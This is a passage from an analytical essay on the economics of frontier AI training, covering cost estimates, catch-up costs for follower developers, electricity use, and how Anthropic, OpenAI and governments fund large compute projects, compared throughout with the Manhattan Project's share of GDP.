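TS Lombard puts AI spending in 2026 at 0.4 percent of GDP in China, 0.2 percent in the eurozone and 0.15 percent in Canada, according to Roeloffs's *U.S. AI Spending to Reach 2% of GDP*. The estimate for China is about the same as the Manhattan Project's peak-year share.

These are one firm's estimates, not official statistics, but they are consistent with the firm's total. TS Lombard expects $800 billion of spending worldwide, with more than 80 percent of it in the United States. That is at least $640 billion, or 2 percent of US GDP, and leaves at most $160 billion for the rest of the world. If China's GDP is about $20 trillion and the eurozone's about $17 trillion, their spending comes to roughly $80 billion (0.4 percent of GDP) and $34 billion (0.2 percent), or $114 billion together, which is below that limit.

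TS Lombard's 2 percent for the United States is much closer to the technology companies' total capital expenditure than to Epoch AI's 0.8 percent, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. If TS Lombard used a similarly broad definition for China and Europe, Epoch AI's method would give lower shares there too.

Spending is also an imperfect guide to computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2. Because of restrictions on chip exports to China, a Chinese company with the same budget can't simply buy the best hardware.

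### Electricity

US data centers of all kinds used about 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. That is about five times the 0.9 percent that Oak Ridge used in its busiest month of the war. The laboratory expected the data center share to reach 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. Much of the electricity data centers used in 2023 went to websites, data storage and business software rather than AI.

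A single site like Colossus 2, however, would use a smaller share of US electricity than Oak Ridge did. If its computing hardware ran at its full 1,246 megawatts all year, it would use about 11 billion kilowatt-hours, or roughly 0.25 percent of US generation, before counting cooling. Oak Ridge's share was more than three times as large, though the grid was much smaller then.

Electricity use and investment also cover different periods. Data centers use power every year they run, so their electricity share reflects everything companies have built so far, while the investment share reflects only what companies are adding this year.

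### The part that trains frontier models

Company accounts and national statistics do not separate the cost of training frontier models from the cost of other data center work, because the same servers can do both.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power was equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May 2026, and that the leading developers used less than half of it. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data and expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares to grow quickly. Colossus 2, the largest site, now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, or about 7 percent of the May total.

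If frontier developers' share of new investment matched their share of computing power, they would account for less than half of Epoch AI's 0.8 percent, or under 0.4 percent of US GDP. That would be no more than about the Manhattan Project's peak share. Their actual share of new investment may be higher, because they are growing faster than other users.

Even that sum would cover much more than training, because developers also use computing power to run experiments and serve customers. Serving customers can be expensive. Meta told investors in October that its Muse model is "very compute-intensive to run" and that it expects to improve the model's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year.

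## Cost estimates for training frontier models and for catching up

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware used, and they usually have to guess some of the inputs.

### From chips to dollars

The basic unit is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. A run on 50,000 chips that lasts 100 days takes 120 million chip-hours. The simplest way to price the run is to multiply its chip-hours by the hourly rent a cloud company charges for the chip. At $2 an hour, the run costs $240 million, and the rent covers the owner's electricity, building and profit.

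A developer that owns its chips pays a different price, which estimators work out from the value the hardware loses during the run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, use a formula that comes to this:

amortized hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The value per chip includes its share of the servers and networking, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which hardware loses value as newer chips do more work per dollar, so a chip keeps about 72 percent of its value after one year. A 100-day run on new hardware uses up about 9 percent of the purchase price, compared with 7 percent if the owner writes the chips off evenly over four years. Electricity is an additional cost.

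Epoch AI used both methods to estimate the cost of training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It estimated that training took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, and renting them at about $2 per chip-hour would cost $490 million. Depreciation plus electricity also comes to $490 million. The match is only weak evidence that the total is right, because both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred largely from vague public statements by xAI.

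Electricity was a small part of the cost. An H100 can draw 0.7 kilowatts. Epoch AI roughly doubles that to account for other computing equipment, adds a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and assumes that average power use is three quarters of the peak. On these assumptions, the run used about 310 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

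When the number of chips is unknown, estimators can start from the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert them like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × share of the peak achieved) × price per chip-hour

They assume that chips run at 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed during the main part of training and cost $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. On the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $225 million at 25 percent of peak speed and $2 per chip-hour. Across both ranges, the cost would be between $120 million and $560 million.

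The range is even wider for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI assumes that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values together give a cost of $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either end, since every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction, but a single published figure for a run like this is still quite uncertain.

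### The trend up to 2023

The usual baseline for growth in training costs comes from Cottier and colleagues. From a database of 796 notable models, they selected 41 released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that were among the ten largest by training computation at release. They estimated that the amortized cost of hardware and energy for the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90 percent confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9).

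Other ways of measuring give similar rates. Using cloud rental prices gives 2.5-fold growth a year, although the individual cost estimates are about twice as high. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips raises the rate to about threefold. Google doesn't sell these chips, so the researchers had to estimate their cost. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months for the largest AI* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a rate equal to 2.8-fold a year.

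GPT-4's training run was the most expensive in the sample, at $40 million. The hardware for it cost about $800 million to buy, so the run used up 5 percent of the purchase price.

On average, the AI chips made up 44 percent of a run's cost, the rest of the servers 29 percent, networking between servers 17 percent and energy 9 percent. Staff pay becomes important when the estimate covers the model's whole development, including experiments. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra, pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, was 29 to 49 percent of the total. Computing hardware was 47 to 64 percent, and energy only 2 to 6 percent. The pay figures are rough because Cottier and colleagues had to guess how much of their time the people listed on each paper (941 for Gemini Ultra) had spent on the model.

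The estimates leave out data center buildings, interest on loans and the cost of acquiring training data. The buildings and their equipment could add quite a lot. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers account for only 60 percent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data center.

If training costs grew 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Cottier and colleagues concluded that only a few large companies and government institutions could afford runs of this size. But $1 billion is about 0.003 percent of US GDP, less than a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year.

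### Newer estimates and missing ones

Grok 4's $490 million was above that trend, which would have reached about $310 million by July 2025. The record cost seems to have grown more slowly since. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, adjusted for inflation. The record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars at that point, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. It had therefore about doubled each year since March 2023, which is at the bottom of the trend's confidence interval. At 2.4-fold a year, it would have grown about eighteenfold.

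Some of the slowdown may be due to missing data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, two of the leading models of 2026, seem to have no credible public estimates of their training cost. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, its first run on that many. OpenAI hasn't said how long the run took. If it lasted 100 days, it used about 240 million chip-hours, nearly the same as Grok 4, but on newer chips that cost more. OpenAI may therefore have already completed a billion-dollar run, though no one outside the company can confirm it.

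The final run is also a small part of what developers spend on computing for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu put its share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The companies spent the rest on experiments, on generating training data, and on models they never released.

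These shares mean that R&D computing costs about four to ten times as much as the final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation of its final run. The two ranges aren't quite comparable, because a company's total includes research that may only benefit later models. Still, the R&D total is probably the better measure of what it costs to stay at the frontier. OpenAI's total was about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, or 0.03 percent of that year's GDP.

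### Years until 0.4 percent of GDP

If a cost grows at a steady rate, the time until it reaches the Manhattan Project's peak-year share is:

t = ln(0.004 × GDP ÷ present cost) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

With GDP of $30.5 trillion, the threshold is the $122 billion that Berg and Ho use. If training costs started at $1 billion and grew 2.4-fold a year, they would reach it in ln(122) ÷ ln(2.4), or about 5.5 years. Starting from $32 billion, about the estimated cost of the Abilene cluster, would take about 1.5 years at the same rate. These calculations are illustrations, not forecasts. The table shows how the number of years changes with the growth rate, and adds OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on R&D computing as a third starting point.

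| Annual growth | $1 billion run | $9 billion of R&D computing | $32 billion cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.8 years | 6.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 2.0-fold | 6.9 years | 3.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 2.4-fold | 5.5 years | 3.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 2.9-fold | 4.5 years | 2.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 4.0-fold | 3.5 years | 1.9 years | 1.0 years |

Varying the growth rate of training costs within its confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9 changes the estimated catch-up time for a training run by about two and a half years. Starting from the cost of a cluster instead of a run changes it by four years. GDP growth has little effect, since growth of 5 percent a year would add only about four months to the 5.5-year estimate.

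Anthropic's spending on computing is growing at roughly the fourfold rate, and OpenAI's is growing threefold, according to Epoch AI. But those totals include serving customers, so they may not be a good guide to the cost of a training run.

Cluster costs have so far grown at close to the 2.4-fold annual rate. The chips, servers and networking at Abilene cost an estimated $21 billion, about 26 times as much as the hardware for GPT-4, which implies growth of about 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's release to the end of 2026. However, nobody has reported a single training run that used the whole site. Growth looks slower after that. The same rate would produce a $122 billion cluster by the middle of 2028, but the largest Stargate site due that year would cost about $66 billion. SpaceX's spending plans for 2027, if carried out, would pass the threshold sooner.

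A $122 billion training run would require a cluster costing far more than $122 billion. If the run used up 7 to 9 percent of the hardware's value, the cluster would cost $1.4 trillion to $1.7 trillion, or around 5 percent of today's GDP. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that AI capital expenditure was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and argued that a sharp acceleration in the production of computing power would require "dramatic economic changes". The 5.5-year result holds only if the economy can keep multiplying its output of chips and power plants for most of that time.

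Developers also can't keep making training runs longer, because a competitor that starts later with better chips and methods will eventually overtake them. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and computation could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Cottier and colleagues cite growth in training time of 1.2-fold a year. Without it, cost growth would fall from 2.4-fold to twofold a year, and the cost of a run would take 6.9 years to rise from $1 billion to the threshold, unless developers added more chips to compensate.

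### Why GPT-5 broke the pattern

The extrapolation assumes that each generation of models takes a larger final training run. However, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 very likely took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search.

The likely reason is a change in method. Developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents (pre-training), then train it further on particular skills and behavior (post-training). Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much computation as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found techniques for "reasoning models" that made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques can cut the pre-training needed for a given performance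 by roughly a factor of ten. In its example, spending on post-training stays at $2 million, while the pre-training needed for the same performance falls from $200 million to $20 million.

OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because Anthropic's models were better at coding than its own, and also lacked enough computing power for the experiments and enough high-quality data.

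OpenAI's R&D computing bill was projected to rise by about 80 percent in 2025, the year it released GPT-5, despite the cheaper run. The cost of the final run can therefore fall, at least for a generation, while the cost of staying at the frontier rises. A forecast based on run costs alone would miss that rise.

Epoch AI expected the fall in run size to be temporary, because post-training computation was growing so fast that it would soon be a large part of the total. Expanding it further would then mean expanding the whole run. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more computation than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's statements about Astra's hardware are consistent with that prediction but can't confirm it without the length of the run.

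### How quickly an old result gets cheaper

Catch-up cost is what a later developer pays to match an existing model. It falls quickly because chips improve and developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. Researchers call the second effect algorithmic progress, but the name may be misleading, since Epoch AI argues that most of it might come from better training data.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress differ widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, describes a study by Ho and colleagues (2024) as the standard source. That study found that the pre-training computation needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 online essay, quotes two similar figures: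 a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold by Gundlach and colleagues. A later estimate of about sixfold, from Epoch AI's work on comparing models across benchmarks, has wide uncertainty.

MIRI's own estimate for catching up is 16- to 60-fold a year. It uses models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and fits a line through the most efficient models at each date. This makes it more relevant to a follower, who can choose the cheapest method available. The rate may be too high if developers have tuned later models to do well on the tests, or if those models do more computation per answer, which moves some of the cost from training to use.

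Even the middle of the range is uncertain. In February 2026, Epoch AI concluded that the computation needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. It warned that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

Catch-up cost combines this progress with the improvement in hardware:

catch-up cost = original cost ÷ (algorithmic progress × hardware improvement)^years

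If algorithmic progress is threefold a year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year as the year before, the cost of achieving a given result falls 3.9-fold a year. A result that cost $1 billion would then cost about $66 million two years later. The table applies the other estimates to the same $1 billion result.

| Algorithmic progress per year | After 4 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
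|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $640 million | $260 million | $66 million |
| 6-fold | $500 million | $130 million | $16 million |
| 16-fold | $360 million | $48 million | $2.3 million |
| 60-fold | $230 million | $13 million | $0.2 million |

The last figure is hard to take literally. These costs cover only the final training run, and a follower also needs staff, data and experiments, which probably don't get cheaper nearly as fast. But even at the lowest rate of decline, a medium-sized company could afford to reproduce a billion-dollar result in about two years.

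### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give some idea of how long catching up takes. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

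The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test with questions about assembling furniture. Models' usefulness at work can also lag behind their test scores. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1, the reasoning model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025, for economically valuable work. They think the open-weight models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

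These followers have much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A simple model shows what that should mean for the lag. Suppose that the leaders' run costs grow 2.4-fold a year, that hardware improves 1.3-fold, and that a follower always spends a tenth of what the leaders do. The follower can then match a model of this age:

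lag in years = ln(10) ÷ ln(2.4 × 1.3 × algorithmic progress)

If progress is threefold a year, the lag is about a year. At 16-fold it is seven months, the actual average for Chinese models, and at 60-fold it is a little over five months. The observed lags therefore fit the catch-up estimates better than the standard threefold rate. A four-month lag would require progress of more than 300-fold a year, which isn't believable. Either the best open-weight developers spend more than a tenth as much as the leaders on a training run, or test scores make them look closer than they are, or they get help that isn't counted in their budgets.

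### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known low figure for training a model comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. The report counts 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. Many people took this as evidence that frontier AI had become cheap.

DeepSeek's figure is plausible as an estimate of the rental cost of one final run, and it is close to the ordinary trend. GPT-4's run cost $40 million, or perhaps $80 million at cloud prices. If the cost of matching GPT-4 fell 3.9-fold a year, a developer could have matched it for $4 million to $7 million by December 2024. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat the trend, but its result doesn't invalidate the trend.

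According to DeepSeek's report, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. If final runs were the same share of DeepSeek's R&D computing as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, all of its R&D computing would cost about $25 million to $58 million. Staff pay would be extra, as would the price of the hardware for a company that buys instead of renting. Cottier and colleagues found that buying the hardware for a frontier model costs ten to a hundred times as much as the part charged to the training run, so a cluster like DeepSeek's, which had 2,048 chips, would probably cost at least tens of millions of dollars.

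DeepSeek's $5.6 million and GPT-4's $40 million are both costs of training runs, so they are better compared with each other than with the $500 billion announced for Stargate, which is for building AI infrastructure.

### Efficiency for leaders and followers

Cheaper training doesn't necessarily reduce the advantage of spending more. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish an access effect, where more developers can afford a given level of performance as its cost falls, from a performance effect, where every developer, including the richest, gets better performance for the same money.

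The two-year example shows both effects. After two years of threefold algorithmic progress, $66 million buys what $1 billion used to buy, but a developer with $1 billion can now train a model that would have cost $15 billion with the old chips and methods. The developer with $1 billion still has 15 times as much effective computation as the one with $66 million. Large spenders may therefore keep reaching new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

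The growing number of large models is evidence for the access effect. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If the growth continues, there will be about 30 such models by early 2027 and more than 200 by early 2030. Part of that growth comes from rising budgets rather than efficiency.

The value of a permanent lead in computation depends on the use. A company that wants software to sort invoices gains little from a better model once it has one that is good enough. Between attackers and defenders of computer networks, being seven months behind could matter a lot. If extra computation improves performance less and less, the same ratio of spending will also buy a smaller advantage over time.

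Followers' low costs depend partly on what leaders have already paid for. Denain and Wu point out that a follower can read published research, pick up rumors, train on the outputs of a leading model (distillation), or learn that something is possible. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which leaders pull ahead with a new method and followers then close the gap by working out how it was done.

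Copying could save an AI developer a much larger share of its costs than it saved the Soviet bomb program, which still had to build the plants. Between 77 and 90 percent of R&D computing at the three companies went to work other than final training runs, and a follower that knows what works can skip some of that work. If followers do skip it, final runs should take up a larger share of their R&D computing than of a leader's. MiniMax's 22.6 percent fits this, but Z.ai's 12.3 percent doesn't really. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video models, though that adjustment understates it. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

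If followers do rely heavily on leaders, their costs would rise if leaders published less and got better at blocking distillation. A company or government trying to reach a new capability first would have nobody to copy, so it would have to pay for failed experiments as well as the final training run.

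## Who pays for frontier AI, and what governments could afford

The claim that rising costs will leave frontier training to states rests on two premises:

1. The cost of frontier training grows faster than national output, so it takes a growing share of it.
2. Above some share of output, only states can pay.

If both are true, governments will eventually take over frontier training. The first has held so far. The cost of the largest known training runs has roughly doubled each year since 2023, while the US economy has grown by about 6 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. Costs can't outgrow the economy forever, but a few more years of growth at this rate would be enough for the argument to hold.

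The second premise gives no figure for the share. It can't be the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent, because Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each plan to invest at least that share of US GDP this year, although some of the money goes abroad or into other businesses. A higher limit might still exist. A government can keep funding something that never earns anything because it can tax, but a company can spend only its earnings and money that investors and lenders expect to get back. The private limit therefore depends more on earnings and expectations than on GDP.

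### What customers pay

Large cloud companies can pay for data centers out of the profits of their existing businesses. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, assumes this in its financial model of a data center. This may be less true now. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever, and that SpaceX has agreed to a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers.

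OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them. Anthropic first published detailed accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). A week later it added third-quarter results, which are unaudited according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from leaked documents and unnamed sources.

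| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion, or $13.5 billion with pay in shares |
| Basis for the 2026 figures | Company filing, unaudited | Press reports, unverified |

*OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (Jin) takes the lower figure for OpenAI's loss from investor documents seen by the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the higher figure. The lower figure implies that OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in.

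Anthropic's customers nearly cover its costs. From January to September it took in $33.2 billion and had operating expenses of $34.5 billion, of which $18.8 billion went to computing and infrastructure, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Rapid growth in computing costs does not prevent private funding if revenue grows much faster. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, while its spending on computing was a little under five times as high.

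The third-quarter loss also overstates the problem. It includes a noncash charge of $2 billion for a donation program, and without that charge Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Headlines about an $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year are even more misleading. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of that loss is an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and the company recorded the increase as a loss.

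Anthropic's revenue is fairly concentrated. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half passed through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those three companies also rent computing power to Anthropic, own shares in it and compete with it.

### Shares, loans and chip suppliers

Investors have given the two developers sums as large as a state program's budget. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. That round was about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project's spending in its most expensive year.

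Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in equity by the end of September. Its IPO in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The company also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to firms including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which would bring the total from both sales to more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). About $1.9 billion of the IPO money, at the offer price, went to the founders for their own shares, so the company's part would be closer to $105 billion, or 0.32 percent of GDP.

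Ordinary debt is still a small source of funding for Anthropic and OpenAI, though both plan to borrow more. Anthropic owed $6.2 billion in September, all of it to Amazon. OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

Companies other than the AI developer do much of the borrowing. In October, four financial firms agreed to fund a new company that will buy $63 billion of chips and networking equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, if Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom will cover the difference between 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. If Anthropic stopped paying with $50 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $25 billion, Broadcom would owe $11.25 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining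 $13.75 billion.

Broadcom has also agreed to accept notes in place of up to $42 billion of Anthropic's lease payments. The notes carry 9 percent interest. If Anthropic misses revenue targets, the rate would be 13 percent and Broadcom could convert the notes into shares at a 15 percent discount. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix have bought shares in Anthropic.

Chip suppliers have a reason to do this, since the money comes back to them as sales. It also means that part of Anthropic's funding comes from companies that would suffer from the same downturn as Anthropic. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating the risk in the wider financial system.

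Anthropic's promises to its suppliers are much larger than its cash. It has signed purchase and lease contracts worth $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, and they run as late as 2045. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) breaks the total down:

| Part of the commitments | Amount |
|---|---|
| Due within 12 months of September 30, 2026 | $69.8 billion |
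| Due by the end of 2030, including the above | $447.5 billion |
| Subject to conditions or rights to cancel | $213.8 billion |
| Total | $895.4 billion |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it doesn't use the capacity. It can leave its contract with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from March. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for chips from Google and AMD because those deals have no fixed price.

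The payments due by 2030 average about $105 billion a year, or 0.32 percent of today's GDP. The $69.8 billion due in the first year is about equal to Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, so paying it would leave nothing for staff or other costs. Anthropic therefore needs its revenue to keep growing, though it has enough cash to survive a bad year.

### One customer and no sales

The US government was the only possible customer for the atomic bomb, and it paid for the plants years before they produced anything. No private investor could have expected a return without a government contract, even if the project had cost a hundredth as much. The bomb's public funding is therefore no evidence that private investors could not fund a project costing 0.4 percent of GDP.

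AI developers sell access to one model while they train the next, so the customers who choose to pay for the current model fund its successor. Anthropic says more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September.

The comparison with the bomb would be closer for a model that a government kept to itself. Such a model would earn nothing from the public, so the government would have to pay its whole cost.

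The US government, the bomb's only customer, also had an advantage over many private customers because it was willing to wait. Congress kept funding the project even though it had no results to show before July 1945. AI companies, by contrast, have to report to investors every quarter.

### How long investors will cover OpenAI's losses

Private funding might therefore last only as long as revenue grows or investors expect it to grow. OpenAI is the best test, because it depends on outside money far more than Anthropic does. Its cash flow forecasts have changed a great deal in less than two years. The first three rows below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, and the next two from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. All of them rest on leaked documents or unnamed sources. Amounts are in billions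 of dollars, and a minus sign means OpenAI spends more than it takes in.

| Date of forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | −8 | −20 | +14 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | −17 | −35 | −69 |
| Early 2026 | −25 | −57 | −179 |
| May 2026 | – | – | −305 |
| July 2026 | – | – | −278 |
| December 2026 | −45 | −40 | – |

In early 2025, OpenAI expected to bring in slightly more cash than it spent over the five years to 2030. By May 2026, it expected to need $305 billion in outside funding. The latest figures look alarming for 2026, but the two-year total of $85 billion is close to the $82 billion that OpenAI forecast in February, so it seems to be spending the money sooner.

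The forecast for 2027 depends on OpenAI's revenue tripling, from $35 billion to about $105 billion. If revenue only doubled and OpenAI didn't cut its spending, it would burn about $75 billion instead of $40 billion.

Investors show some signs of having become more careful. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. It has cut a planned funding round to $20 billion and given investors more time to decide. Yet in the same weeks investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had first asked, although technology stocks had fallen by more than a tenth since early October. Investors seem to be choosing between developers rather than abandoning frontier AI.

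OpenAI would also need investors to cover only a quarter of its planned spending. Under the July plan, it would spend $1,118 billion by 2030, including $856 billion on computing and infrastructure, and take in $840 billion from customers. Investors would cover the remaining $278 billion. That averages $56 billion a year, or 0.17 percent of GDP, which is less than half of the Manhattan Project's peak-year share.

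Private funding is conditional, but that alone does not show that training would pass to states. If investors stopped paying, OpenAI would have to train smaller models or sell itself to a richer company. Other developers would face the same reluctant investors, and chips would get cheaper as orders fell. The cost of training frontier models would level off or fall. Governments would take over training only if they wanted models that customers and investors had just judged not worth the money. They might want them for military reasons or out of fear of a rival, but that is a further premise that does not depend on how much training costs.

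### Public money so far

Some states invest in private AI developers. Anthropic says that GIC, a Singaporean state fund, co-led its Series H funding round, and that Temasek, also owned by Singapore, and Abu Dhabi's MGX took part. GIC says the money will go to safety research, more computing and new products. The funds hold minority stakes and invest for a return, as the private investors do, and they do not run the company.

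The European Union has tried to support clusters directly. In early 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", large computing sites shared between public and private partners. By June 2025 it had received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that a year later the Commission had still not issued its formal call for proposals and nobody had started building. OpenAI's site at Abilene had its first chips in June 2025 and about 100,000 running by December. The entire €20 billion would cover about three quarters of the cost of a site like Abilene.

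China has put more than $150 billion into its chip and AI supply chain since 2014, plus a 2024 support package worth up to $47.5 billion. The first sum averages less than $15 billion a year, or under 0.1 percent of China's current GDP. Most of this money is meant to build an industry that can make chips rather than to buy a cluster.

American federal money has mostly gone to suppliers. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants and other awards it had already promised the company. That November the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. Together these come to about 0.03 percent of GDP. A loan costs taxpayers much less than its face value if the borrower repays it.

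Governments also help with permits, land and tax breaks, which don't appear in any total of public spending on AI. The Department of Energy has offered sites for data centers on its own land, including at Oak Ridge. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the value of some of this help in their model of a 100-megawatt American data center worth about $10 billion over its life.

| Change | Loss to the owner |
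|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

A permit that saves a year is therefore worth about 60 percent more to the owner than typical state tax breaks, and it costs the government almost nothing. If the figures scale in proportion to capacity, saving a year would be worth over $5 billion to a one-gigawatt site. As the Carnegie researchers say, these results depend on many uncertain assumptions about revenue and prices. The order of the rows is probably more reliable than the amounts.

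Tax breaks use public money even though no agency makes a payment. At the model's rate, they would be worth about $3.4 billion per gigawatt. Purchases are different, because a government that pays for access to a model is a customer, and its payments help the developer in the same way a company's would.

### Epoch AI's model of a national project

In November 2024, the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. The Commission can't fund such a program itself. Its recommendation and the Department of Energy's later comparisons of AI to the Manhattan Project led Berg and Ho to ask how large a training run an American national project could carry out by the end of 2027.

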